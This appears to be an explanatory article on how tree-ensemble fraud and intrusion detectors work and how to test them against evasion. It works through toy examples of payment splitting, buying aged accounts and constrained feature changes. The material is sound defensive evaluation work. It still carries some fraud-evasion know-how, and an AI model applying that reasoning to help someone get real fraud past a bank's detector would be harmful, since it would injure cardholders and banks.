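# Testing tree-ensemble fraud and intrusion detectors against adversaries

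## How does a tree ensemble flag fraud or an intrusion?

Fraud and intrusion detectors both have to pick out a few harmful events from a stream of mostly harmless ones, such as card payments at a bank or connections on a company's network. A detector gives each event a score and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Fraud is too rare for anyone to check every payment by hand, but card fraud still cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud detectors under attack.

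Many of these detectors are tree ensembles, models that add or average the outputs of many decision trees. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists detecting malware, phishing and online fraud among their uses. Attackers in all three areas adapt. A fraudster has good reason to learn what triggers a detector and avoid it, so the detector needs to be tested against adversaries as well as on past data.

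### Decision trees and how they combine

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on an event's features, which are the numbers and categories that describe it. Each test compares one feature with a fixed value, called the split. The answer determines which branch to follow, either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the number that the tree outputs.

An invented detector with three trees is small enough to work by hand:

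| Tree | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount under 200 | −1 |
| 1 | Amount 200 or more | +2 |
| 2 | Fewer than 4 payments in the past hour | −1 |
| 2 | 4 or more payments in the past hour | +2 |
| 3 | Account at least 30 days old | −1 |
| 3 | Younger account, amount under 300 | +2 |
| 3 | Younger account, amount 300 or more | 0 |

The detector adds the three trees' outputs and raises an alarm if the sum is 0 or more. For a payment of 620, the fifth in an hour, from a 10-day-old account, tree 1 gives 2, tree 2 gives 2 and tree 3 gives 0. The sum is 4, so the detector flags the payment.

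Lowering the amount from 620 to 310 doesn't change the score, because no tree has a split between those two values. At 299 the score rises to 6, because tree 3 now gives +2, and at 199 it drops to 3. The score changes only when a feature crosses a split, and a smaller payment can look more suspicious than a larger one. Because the score is flat between splits, attacks that rely on a model's gradient need a substitute for it.

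Real ensembles learn their splits from labelled examples. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the usual training algorithm starts at the top of the tree, tries every feature with every possible split value, and keeps the pair with the largest gain:

Gain = s(I) − s(I_L, I_R)

Here I is the set of training examples that reach the test, I_L and I_R are the groups that go left and right, and s measures how mixed the classes are. s is often Gini impurity, which for two classes equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of fraud. A group of ten fraudulent and ten legitimate payments has an impurity of 0.5. A split that separates them perfectly reduces the impurity to 0, for a gain of 0.5. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group until no split gives a gain or the tree reaches a set depth.

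For K trees f_1 to f_K, the ensemble's output on an input x is

score(x) = a × [f_1(x) + … + f_K(x)]

A random forest averages the outputs of its trees (a = 1/K). The trees grow in parallel, each from a random sample of the training data, and each split considers only a random subset of the features. This randomness makes the trees err in different ways, so averaging cancels some of the errors. Gradient boosting instead adds the outputs (a = 1). Its trees grow in sequence, and each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones, which stay fixed. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known libraries for gradient boosting. The three-tree detector has the boosted form. Boosted classifiers usually convert the sum into a probability with the logistic function, which maps a sum of 0 to 50% and a sum of 4 to about 98%.

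The trees produce only a score. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold at which a score raises an alarm, and that choice trades false alarms against missed fraud. With the threshold at 0, a payment of 250, the first in an hour, from a three-year-old account scores 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and raises an alarm, although it could easily be legitimate. Raising the threshold to 1 would let that payment through, but it would also let through a payment of 150 that is the fifth in an hour from an equally old account. That payment also scores 0, and it looks much more like fraud with a stolen card.

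### From event to action

Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, describe the path of a card payment at a European retail bank. Their system is a representative profile, not a particular bank's deployment, but it has the usual parts. The raw event is a payment request. Software turns it into a row of 87 features in four groups:

- the transaction itself, such as amount, currency and type of merchant
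- location, such as the distance from the cardholder's home region
- the device and the method of authentication
- recent behaviour, such as the number of payments and total spending over the past hour, day and week

The behavioural features come from the account's history, so the bank has to look them up or keep a running count. An XGBoost model of 250 trees, each at most six tests deep, then scores the row. If the probability of fraud exceeds the threshold, the bank blocks the payment automatically or sends it to an analyst, depending on the payment's value and the margin of confidence. The time limit for the whole process is 200 milliseconds.

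The European Central Bank questioned 13 banks for its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). All of those using AI against fraud kept a human somewhere in the process, though in some cases only for oversight afterwards, for example when a client complains.

Intrusion detectors process network traffic in a similar way. *BARS* (2026), a paper on reducing false alarms, divides the process into four stages: capturing the traffic, extracting features, selecting the useful ones, and classifying. Detectors normally analyze flows, which are summary records of individual connections. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu, 2026) defines a flow as a sequence of packets with the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol. CICFlowMeter, an open-source tool that most researchers in the field use, assembles packets into flows and computes 80 statistics for each, including duration,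 packet counts and the time between packets.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of labelled traffic. Zaro removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which can reveal the label without describing the attack, and gave the classifiers the remaining 82 numeric features per flow. A random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees each turned each flow's features into a score. In a working system, a high score becomes an alert for the analysts in a security operations centre.

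Zaro chooses the threshold by a common method, scoring harmless flows that the model did not train on and taking the 99th percentile of their scores. About 1% of harmless flows will then raise an alarm, but this rate can drift over time. When Zaro set the threshold on earlier traffic and measured on later traffic, the random forest flagged 1.6% of harmless flows and XGBoost 1.4%. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) handles such drift in payments by recomputing the threshold from recent scores to keep the false-alarm rate within its budget.

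### Measuring a detector

Every alarm is right or wrong, and so is every decision to let an event pass. A confusion matrix counts the four outcomes. The profile by Mestre and colleagues has about 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent, and gives the model a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.83. Applied to one day's payments, those figures imply roughly this matrix:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
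|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 2,789 | 571 | 3,360 |
| Legitimate | 1,139 | 4,195,501 | 4,196,640 |

The **detection rate**, or recall, is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags (2,789 of 3,360, or 83%). The **false-positive rate** is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags (1,139 of 4,196,640, or 0.027%). **Precision** is the share of alarms that are true (2,789 of 3,928, or 71%). When attacks are rare, nearly three in ten alarms can be false even if the false-positive rate is far below 1%, because that rate is a share of all legitimate inputs, while precision is a share of alarms.

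Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here because this detector reaches 99.96% and one that never raised an alarm would reach 99.92%. Zeng and colleagues therefore prefer PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered from the highest score. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that ranks payments at random scores about the share of fraud in the data. The more familiar ROC-AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud outscores a randomly chosen legitimate payment. Random ranking scores 0.5. The two measures can give rather different impressions of the same model. Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, trained XGBoost on simulated payments and tested it on 58,264 more, 385 of them fraudulent. The model's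 ROC-AUC was 0.885. Its average precision, a standard estimate of PR-AUC, was 0.635, against a random baseline of about 0.007.

Both summaries cover every possible threshold, but a bank uses one at a time. The **operating point** is the threshold in use, together with the detection rate and false-positive rate it gives. A model can have a good summary score and a bad operating point. In one of Zaro's tests, the training data contained no port scans, in which an intruder probes a machine for open services. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on them but detected only 10% at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the scans scored higher than most harmless traffic, but lower than the highest-scoring 1% of it, which sets the threshold. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) notes that fraud teams often care most about precision at a fixed number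 of alerts or recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Why trees are still in use

Surveys suggest that tree ensembles are among the AI methods banks use most. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported AI uses, not only those for fraud. Transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, were second at 10%. A year later, the ECB's workshops found that banks were using established techniques such as gradient boosting against fraud, and that none were using generative AI for it. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report from the same workshops that banks also use neural networks against fraud, and warn against generalising from so few banks.

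Accuracy is no longer the obvious reason to choose trees. They now compete with tabular foundation models, neural networks that are trained in advance on huge numbers of tables and then read a user's training data as context. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developer's own report on one such model, states that these models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) gives a ranking for the TabArena benchmark in which the best foundation model has an Elo rating (a score from head-to-head comparisons) of 2019, against 1402 for XGBoost after tuning and ensembling.

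*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found much closer results with an older version of TabPFN and default settings. Across 1,815 datasets, boosted trees came first on 31.6%, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Trees tended to win where features were heavily skewed, as payment amounts and packet counts often are. A split depends only on the order of a feature's values, so a few enormous ones do little harm.

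Trees keep a clear speed advantage on cheap hardware. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, measured 1.2 to 1.4 milliseconds for boosted trees on a single processor core, and 151 to 1,275 milliseconds for foundation models on a graphics processor. The best foundation model was more accurate, with an average AUC of 0.908 against 0.876 for the best trees, though the trees were not tuned for individual datasets. Tanna and colleagues say that a fraud scorer must answer within 2 milliseconds. That limit looks strict compared with the 200 milliseconds in the profile by Mestre and colleagues, which the fastest foundation model would just meet, with 49 milliseconds left for everything else. The speed gap also shrinks for large batches. The Xiaomi-TabLDM ranking lists 0.42 seconds per thousand predictions for TabPFN-3 and 0.39 for tuned XGBoost. The case for trees is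 therefore strongest when events arrive one at a time and the hardware is ordinary.

Tree ensembles suit network monitoring. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that LightGBM and random forests handle a flow in under 100 microseconds on one core, or more than 10,000 flows a second. Large language models are a poor substitute so far. *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (2026) compared the two on 5G traffic and found that trees were better at detection, faster and cheaper, though it tested only one dataset and one fairly small language model.

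Detectors may also come to use trees trained to imitate better models. Tanna and colleagues trained XGBoost to imitate a foundation model and got an AUC of 0.882, a small gain over ordinary boosted trees, at a latency of 1.9 milliseconds. The largest payment networks may use transformers instead. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) is a transformer that learns from payment histories, and in November 2025 the company was working towards full production use.

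### Evasion

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that the detector lets it pass. To evade the three-tree detector, an attacker must bring the score below 0 while still carrying out the fraud. A test of evasion must specify what the attacker knows and how much they may change.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure. The strongest attacker that Chen and colleagues consider has the trees, their parameters and the score, and could read the splits at 200, 300, 4 payments and 30 days from the table above. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the result, which may be a score or just whether the payment went through.

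The perturbation budget limits how far the attacker may change an input. Researchers often put all features on a common scale and apply the same cap to each one, which is called an L∞ budget. The cap is hard to interpret until it is converted back to the features' original units. Zaro let the attacker change 42 of the 82 flow features, and a budget of 0.2 on the rescaled features allowed a typical changeable feature to grow by a factor of about 1.9. A budget of 0.5 allowed a factor of 5, which Zaro treats as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

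Suppose a test of the three-tree detector lets the amount of the 620 payment change by up to 250 and holds everything else fixed. The amount can then range from 370 to 870, which crosses no split, so the score stays at 4. If the test allows a change of up to 450, the amount can drop below 200, but the score falls only to 3 and the detector still flags the payment. To get the score below 0, the fraudster would also have to change the number of payments in the hour and the age of the account.

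## How does attacking a detector differ from attacking an image classifier?

The perturbation budget comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker alters a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. The change has to be small because the picture must still show what it showed before. For a fraudster, a large change is as good as a small one if the money still arrives, because nobody compares the fraudulent payment with the one the fraudster first planned.

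Tests of detectors often use the method for attacking image classifiers, even though its assumptions hold for pixels and fail for most rows of a feature table. A careless test can therefore make a detector look much weaker or much stronger than it is.

### How image tests measure a change

Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the difference between them. An L-p norm turns δ into a single number, its size. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, use four of them:

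- L0 is the number of features that changed.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ_1| + … + |δ_n|.
- L2 is the straight-line distance, √(δ_1² + … + δ_n²).
- L∞ is the largest single change, max |δ_i|.

The test sets a budget ε and searches for the x′ that most increases the classifier's error, subject to ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε.

In an image, every feature is the brightness of a pixel, on the same scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker can set each one independently. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) shows why this independence matters. It proves that an attack that succeeds on feature vectors will also succeed in reality if the attacker knows how to make every permitted feature change in the real object. Digital images meet this condition, but payments and network flows generally don't.

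The three-tree detector shows how mixed units affect the norms. Suppose a fraudster replaces the payment of 620, the fifth in an hour from a 10-day-old account, with a payment of 199, the third in an hour from a 30-day-old account. The change is (−421, −2, +20), so L0 is 3, L1 is 443, L2 is about 421.5 and L∞ is 421. The amount dominates L1, L2 and L∞, and recording it in cents would raise L∞ to 42,100 without changing the payment.

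The usual remedy is to rescale the features. If they range over 1,000 currency units, 10 payments and 1,000 days, dividing each change by its feature's range gives (−0.421, −0.2, +0.02) and an L∞ norm of 0.421. The changes are now on a common scale, but the change in account age has become the smallest of the three, even though it may be the only one the fraudster cannot make.

### Why features are not pixels

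Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, imagine a fraud detector that reads only the amount and the device. There is no good way to say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and each norm handles such changes badly. As Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaFA*, L2 and L∞ may let an attack alter many features at once and don't distinguish a yes-or-no feature from one with a huge range. L0 limits how many features change but not how far each one moves.

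Attacks designed for pixels fail most obviously on categories. Software often stores a category as a group of columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest (one-hot encoding). These attacks treat those columns as ordinary numbers.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a CatBoost intrusion detector with an accuracy of 99.7%. The detector used four features of each network flow: the bytes sent by the source, the longest gap between the source's packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. Two methods from image research, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, made the detector classify all 737 malicious flows as benign. But the records they produced were invalid. HopSkipJump, for example, put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1.

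Silva and colleagues then repaired each attacked record by rounding the byte count and keeping only one category active. The attack success rate fell to 48.3% for HopSkipJump and 12.2% for Boundary Attack. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, reached 84.5%.

The misleading test could therefore make the detector look either weaker or safer than it was. Counting the invalid records gave a success rate of 100%. Discounting them without running a better attack made the detector look safe, with a worst-case score of 73 out of 100 under the original image methods. That score fell to 13 under the repaired methods and A2PM. Even the 84.5% is not a rate of real evasion, because the rules checked only that each record was well formed, not that an intrusion would still work over a different protocol.

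Features also depend on one another. The total bytes in a flow equal the number of packets times their average size, so a test that raises only the total describes a flow that cannot exist. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a phishing page on which every link is empty but a fifth of the links lead to other sites. Some features also have hard limits. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) notes that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes and that some flow collectors cap the duration they record. A norm does not capture these dependencies or limits. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) reports that a standard norm-bounded attack on census data produced records that visibly departed from the original distribution.

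Experts can write such rules by hand, or software can look for them. Ben-Tov and colleagues mine a dataset for combinations of values that should not occur together, allowing a small share of exceptions. This saves work, but the dataset only shows which combinations have been rare so far. A rare combination may still be possible, and an attacker may be the first to try it.

Finally, the attacker can change only some features, either directly or through their own behaviour. These features are called mutable. The amount of a payment is mutable, but the recent number of frauds at a shop's payment terminal is not. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that fraudsters generally can't even see that number.

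Deciding which features an attacker can change takes judgement, and researchers differ. For a public set of about 600,000 online transactions, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change the card type, email domain and device type. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Polino and Zanero let the attacker freely change two other features, which Lunghi and colleagues give as the time and the amount.

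An attack's published success rate means little unless the reader knows which rules the attack had to obey, and many studies leave some rules out. According to the systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), 33 of 53 studies considered which features an attacker could change, and 38 considered structural rules such as types and ranges. Only 13 considered both of these as well as the relations between features.

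### From the feature table to the real event

Attackers make payments and send packets, and the detector receives features computed from them. Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of possible feature rows the feature space and the set of real objects, such as payments and packets, the problem space. A function φ turns a real object z into its feature row, φ(z) = x. This function usually has no inverse, because many different sequences of payments produce the same average, and some feature rows correspond to no payments at all. An attacker who has found an evading row must still find a real event that produces that row or one close enough to it.

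Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on that event. They developed them mainly for software, but all four carry over.

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker is able to make. A fraudster with a stolen card can choose an amount but cannot delete the cardholder's past payments.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. The payment must still deliver money or goods, and the hostile traffic must still carry out the intrusion.
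- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who examines it, such as the analyst who opens an alert.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever happens before the model sees the data. Pierazzi and colleagues cite attacks that disguise a malicious app by declaring extra permissions. The app still works, but a defender can detect unused permissions and strip them out.

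Meeting these constraints usually changes features the attacker didn't intend to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unwanted changes side-effect features, written η. The attacker aims for x + δ but gets x + δ + η. In their software example, adding one function call to a program also requires adding valid inputs for that call and the other code it depends on, all of which affects the features. The attacker doesn't choose these extra changes, so they may lower or raise the detector's score.

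Splitting a payment has the same effect in the three-tree detector. Four payments of 155 total 620, and each is below the split at 200. But each also adds one to the number of payments in the past hour. On an account older than 30 days with no other recent activity, the first three would score −3 and pass. The fourth would reach the split at 4 payments, score −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 and raise an alarm. A test that lowered the amount without raising the count would wrongly show all four passing.

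Apruzzese and colleagues describe the equivalent for network traffic. An attacker who wants a longer connection can increase the duration in the row when working in the feature space, but in the problem space has to change the malware so that it communicates more slowly. The delays will also alter the time between packets and the rate at which bytes arrive, which are also features.

### Features built from history

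A customer's total spending over the past week is an engineered feature, meaning that software computes it from raw records. An attacker can change such a feature only indirectly, by adding new payments or waiting for old ones to fall outside the week.

Suppose a detector divides each amount by the cardholder's average over the past 30 days and treats a ratio above 5 as suspicious. The cardholder has made 20 payments averaging 40, a total of 800. A payment of 600 has a ratio of 15. To bring the ratio down to 5, the average must rise to 120. With extra payments of 200 each, this takes 20 of them:

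(800 + 20 × 200) / (20 + 20) = 120

The number of payments in the month has doubled and total spending has risen from 800 to 4,800, so any features that track those quantities have also changed. A fraudster who could make those 20 payments unnoticed would have little need to make the last one.

The fraudster would also have to know the card's history. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on automated attacks against card-fraud detectors, notes that seeing past transactions means compromising the customer's device, which is much harder than stealing or cloning a card. Without the history, the fraudster can't tell what average the detector will compare the new payment with. The same payment may also pass on one card and fail on another, so the fraudster learns little about the next card from a success on this one. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that transactions that reproduce a chosen set of aggregated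 features are extremely hard to find and may not exist.

A fair test has to alter the raw fields, recompute every average and count that depends on them, and only then score the row. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2025), from the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, uses approximations to make this fast enough for complex summaries over time, and notes that methods for similar settings had skipped the recomputation. Skipping it gives the simulated attacker too much control over averages. It can also make an attack look easier than it is, because the test ignores side effects on later payments.

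Engineered features make attacks harder but don't prevent them. Counts over a short period reset if the attacker waits, and a new account has no history for the attacker's behavior to contradict.

### What a change costs the attacker

Kireev and colleagues propose replacing distance with money. Let c(x, x′) be what it costs the attacker to turn x into x′, and g(x′) what a successful attack earns. The utility of the attack is

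u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

A rational attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ, or equivalently if c(x, x′) ≤ g(x′) − τ. The attacker's budget, g(x′) − τ, varies between frauds because a payment of $2,000 justifies more effort than one of $200. This constraint also allows changes that a norm would exclude as too large, such as raising the amount from $200 to $2,000, which gains the attacker more money if it gets past the detector.

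He et al. argue that imperceptibility still matters in tables because a person can easily spot an altered value. They measure it by an example's distance from both the original and normal data. For fraud, the second measure is much easier to justify, because an analyst sees only the payment that was made. That payment has to resemble other customers' payments but needn't resemble the fraudster's original plan. Kireev et al. would include the risk of discovery in the attacker's utility by subtracting the expected loss from the gain.

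Costs also depend on direction, which no L-p norm can express because it treats an increase and a decrease alike. Chen and colleagues list five factors that determine the cost of moving a feature:

- economics, such as the price of a new server compared with that of a new domain name
- functionality, since some changes would disable the attack
- suspiciousness, since a burst of extra activity attracts attention
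- monotonicity, their term for a difference between the cost of increasing a feature and that of decreasing it
- the attack seed, meaning whether the attacker starts from a malicious example or a benign one

They apply these factors to 25 features of links posted on Twitter. A spam link usually passes through a chain of redirects before it reaches the landing page, which holds the harmful content. Six of their ratings show how lopsided the costs can be:

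| Feature | Cost to decrease | Cost to increase |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of domains per address hosting landing pages | High | Negligible |
| Average number of addresses per landing page | Low | High |
| Distance covered by the redirects | High | Negligible |
| Countries in the chain | Medium | Negligible |
| Tweets by the account | Negligible | Medium |
| Hashtags | Negligible | Low |

Spammers save money by putting many domains on a few "bulletproof" servers, whose operators tolerate abuse. Reducing the number of domains per address means renting more of those servers. The distance feature is also expensive to reduce, because spammers often use hijacked machines scattered around the world, while the redirects of an ordinary link tend to stay within one or two countries. To imitate an ordinary link, a spammer would have to pay for machines that are close together. Sending more tweets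 costs little money but can push an account into the most suspicious few per cent.

Chen and colleagues turn the ratings into a box constraint. For each feature j, the attacker may choose any value in

[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j]

where l_j limits decreases and h_j limits increases. Cheap directions get wide limits and expensive ones get narrow limits. One of their settings allows 8% of the feature's maximum for negligible cost, 4% for low, 2% for medium and nothing for high. If the distance feature stands at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, its interval is [0.50, 0.58], and if the tweet count stands at 0.50, its interval is [0.42, 0.52]. An L∞ budget of 0.08 would give both features [0.42, 0.58], including shorter distances that the spammer can barely afford.

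The box limits each feature separately, which is a weakness because an attacker can push all of them to their limits at once without any extra penalty. Chen and colleagues therefore also test against an attacker who minimises a total cost, the sum of all the changes weighted by feature and direction. The setting above gives a unit of change a weight of 1 in a negligible-cost direction, 2 in a low-cost one and 4 in a medium-cost one, and rules out high-cost changes. They use the same box to train more resistant trees.

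The ratings only rank costs. "Medium" is an expert's opinion of the cost to spammers, and prices change. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on these costs, because a detector that withstands an attacker with cheap accounts and servers will also withstand one who pays more for them.

### What the attacker knows and controls

What an attacker knows is a separate question from what an attack costs. Apruzzese and colleagues break the attacker's power over an intrusion detector into five elements and judge how realistic each one is. They assume an attacker who already controls at least one machine inside the network and wants to stay hidden.

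| Element | What it gives the attacker | How realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The ability to read or alter the examples the model learned from | Unlikely, since it normally requires breaking into a protected machine or the vendor's network |
| Feature set | Knowledge of what the model reads | Partial knowledge is realistic, full knowledge is not |
| Detection model | Knowledge of the trained model, such as its trees and splits | Unlikely |
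| Feedback | The detector's response to trial inputs | Limited at best, unless the attacker can buy the same product |
| Depth of manipulation | Changes to the traffic itself, or directly to the feature rows | Changes to traffic are realistic, changes to rows are not |

An attacker can realistically know some of the features because intrusion detectors tend to use similar ones. An experienced attacker can guess that they include duration and byte counts. Changing feature rows directly would require control of the software that computes them, and an attacker with that much access would have easier ways to stay hidden. Every test on feature vectors therefore simulates an attack, and the tester has to check separately that real traffic could produce the rows.

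Attackers get less feedback from a real detector than they do in many black-box tests. An intrusion detector usually sends its alerts to an administrator's console, where the attacker can't see them. Each trial also adds suspicious traffic, and sending the trials slowly enough to escape notice can take days or weeks. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker alters real traffic and has partial knowledge of the features, but gets no feedback and has no access to the training data.

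Fraudsters get somewhat more feedback, because they find out at once whether a payment went through. Lunghi and colleagues say this feedback is unreliable because an investigator may review an accepted payment later and block the card. Each stolen card costs money, the bank limits how often it can be used, and the model may change while the fraudster is studying it. The number of cards therefore matters as much as the number of queries. A fraudster with unlimited cards could use each one once and hardly worry about delayed blocks, but Lunghi and colleagues don't consider this scenario viable.

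Defenders have a good reason to run white-box tests, even though these judgements seem to count against them. Pierazzi and colleagues assume perfect knowledge because a defence should not depend on secrets that could leak. The white-box case also gives an upper bound on vulnerability, according to He and colleagues. That bound may be loose. Carminati and colleagues found that greater knowledge did not significantly raise an attacker's success against banking fraud detectors until the attacker knew everything.

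Overestimating what an attacker knows is also less risky than overestimating what they can change. An attacker may learn the model's splits through a leak, a former employee or a purchased copy of the product, but none of these would let them edit a cardholder's past transactions. A sensible worst case therefore assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model but can make only the changes available to them in the real world.

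### One payment, two verdicts

The three-tree detector is small enough to check completely. An attacker with full knowledge wants to get the payment of 620 through, and the alarm sounds at a score of 0 or more. Only the splits matter, so every possible payment falls into one of these cases:

| Amount | Payments in the past hour | Score, account under 30 days old | Score, account at least 30 days old |
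|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | Fewer than 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Under 200 | 4 or more | 3 | 0 |
| 200 to under 300 | Fewer than 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 200 to under 300 | 4 or more | 6 | 3 |
| 300 or more | Fewer than 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 or more | 4 or more | 4 | 3 |

Suppose first that the account's age is fixed at 10 days. The fraudster can choose any amount and any rate of payment. The lowest score they can reach comes from a small payment at a slow rate, which scores −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 and still raises an alarm. No evading row exists, however skilled or knowledgeable the fraudster is.

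Now suppose the fraudster can obtain an account at least 30 days old. Changing the age alone lowers the score from 4 to 3, and changing the age and one other feature lowers it no further than 0. With all three changes, the score is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and the payment passes. The trees and the threshold are the same as before, so whether the detector is secure depends on what we assume the fraudster can acquire.

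In their tests on Twitter bots, Kireev and colleagues assume that attackers can change an account's age by buying an existing account on a darknet market. Whether attackers could do the same at a particular bank depends on how the bank opens and monitors accounts, which the model's developers may know little about.

The second verdict is less absolute once the fraudster's costs are included. If an aged account costs 250 (an invented price), one payment of 199 loses 51, two earn 148 and three earn 347. Three is the most that fit into an hour without reaching the split. The detector still lets the fraud through, but it forces the fraudster to buy an account, keep the payments small and use the account more than once before the bank closes it. If the bank closed such accounts after the first payment, the evasion would still be possible but would lose money.

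The first verdict could change too, because it depends on the threshold. If the bank raised the threshold from 0 to 1 to reduce false alarms, a small, slow payment from the 10-day-old account would score 0 and pass, so the fraudster would no longer need an aged account.

### Why norm-bounded tests are still useful

Norm-bounded tests are worth keeping despite their many faults, mainly because realistic tests take more work. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that attacks on real objects require manual effort and expert knowledge, which researchers have to supply afresh for each domain. A norm-bounded test needs only the model, some data and a limit on how much the attack may change each input, so a team can run one every time it retrains a detector.

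Using a common grid of budgets also makes results easier to compare. He et al. attack four kinds of model on 11 datasets with the same budgets, from 0.01 to 1 on rescaled features. None of the models is a tree ensemble, but the design would work for one. Two banks with different features and different assumptions about fraudsters' costs could both report how performance falls along the grid, but they could hardly compare cost-based results.

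A norm-bounded test can also serve as a stress test. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some feature row evades the detector and obeys the constraints on the features. If no such row exists within a generous limit, there is no real attack within that limit either. To rule out all real attacks this way, the limit must cover everything the attacker can do, and the search must be complete, since an incomplete search may have missed the row.

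The three-tree detector shows what happens when the first condition fails. On the rescaled features, an L∞ budget of 0.2 lets the amount fall to 420, the count fall to 3 and the age rise to 210 days. The lowest score within that budget is 0, so the test finds no evasion. That result is misleading if the fraudster can buy an aged account and lower the amount to 199. A budget of 0.45 is large enough to find the evasion, but nobody can exploit it if the account's age is fixed.

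A simple improvement is to keep the norm but freeze the features that the attacker cannot change, as Zaro did for network flows. With the account's age frozen, the three-tree detector passes at every budget, which is correct for an attacker who cannot change the age. For detectors with thousands of features, Chen and colleagues suggest an L∞ limit by default and cost-based limits for selected features.

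## Why is evasion the main concern?

Besides evading a detector, an attacker could corrupt its training data, build a copy of it, or overwhelm its operators with false alarms. The argument for testing evasion first assumes that the attacker profits from each missed case, controls their own inputs, needs no access to training, and often learns whether an attempt worked. All four assumptions are reasonable for card payments, but the last is doubtful for network intrusions.

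### What a missed case is worth

According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, 4% more than the year before, in a record 4.06 million cases. Unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, accounted for £703 million. The other £576 million was authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into paying. The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (European Banking Authority, 2025) puts losses in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments, up from €3.5 billion in 2023.

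These totals show what an attacker stands to gain, although they cover all successful fraud, much of which may have involved no attempt to fool a detector. UK banks used detectors and other controls to stop 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, so about 30p got through. A fraudster who could get 40p through instead would make a third more from the same stolen cards. The average card fraud was worth only £158 in 2025, down from £410 in 2015, so a fraudster needs a method that works repeatedly.

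An intruder's gain is harder to value in money. A flow that the detector misses earns the intruder nothing by itself, but it lets them stay in the network and continue towards their goal.

### What the attacker controls and learns

A fraudster supplies part of the feature row with every payment, without any access to the bank's systems. *FRAUD-RLA* describes a payment as three groups of features:

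x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

The fraudster controls the features x_c, which include the amount. They know x_k, such as the card number, but can't change it. They don't know x_u, such as the card's payment history. The detector's output f(x) is 1 if it blocks the payment and 0 if it lets it through, so the fraudster's reward is 1 − f(x). The fraudster tries to collect the largest total reward before the cards run out.

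Attacks on image classifiers usually send many trial queries before the real attempt. A fraudster can't practice first, because every payment is both a trial and a real attempt. They have to choose between repeating what worked and risking a card to find something better. But human investigators see only the most suspicious payments, so passing the automatic check is usually enough. An approval may still mislead the fraudster if the bank reviews the payment later.

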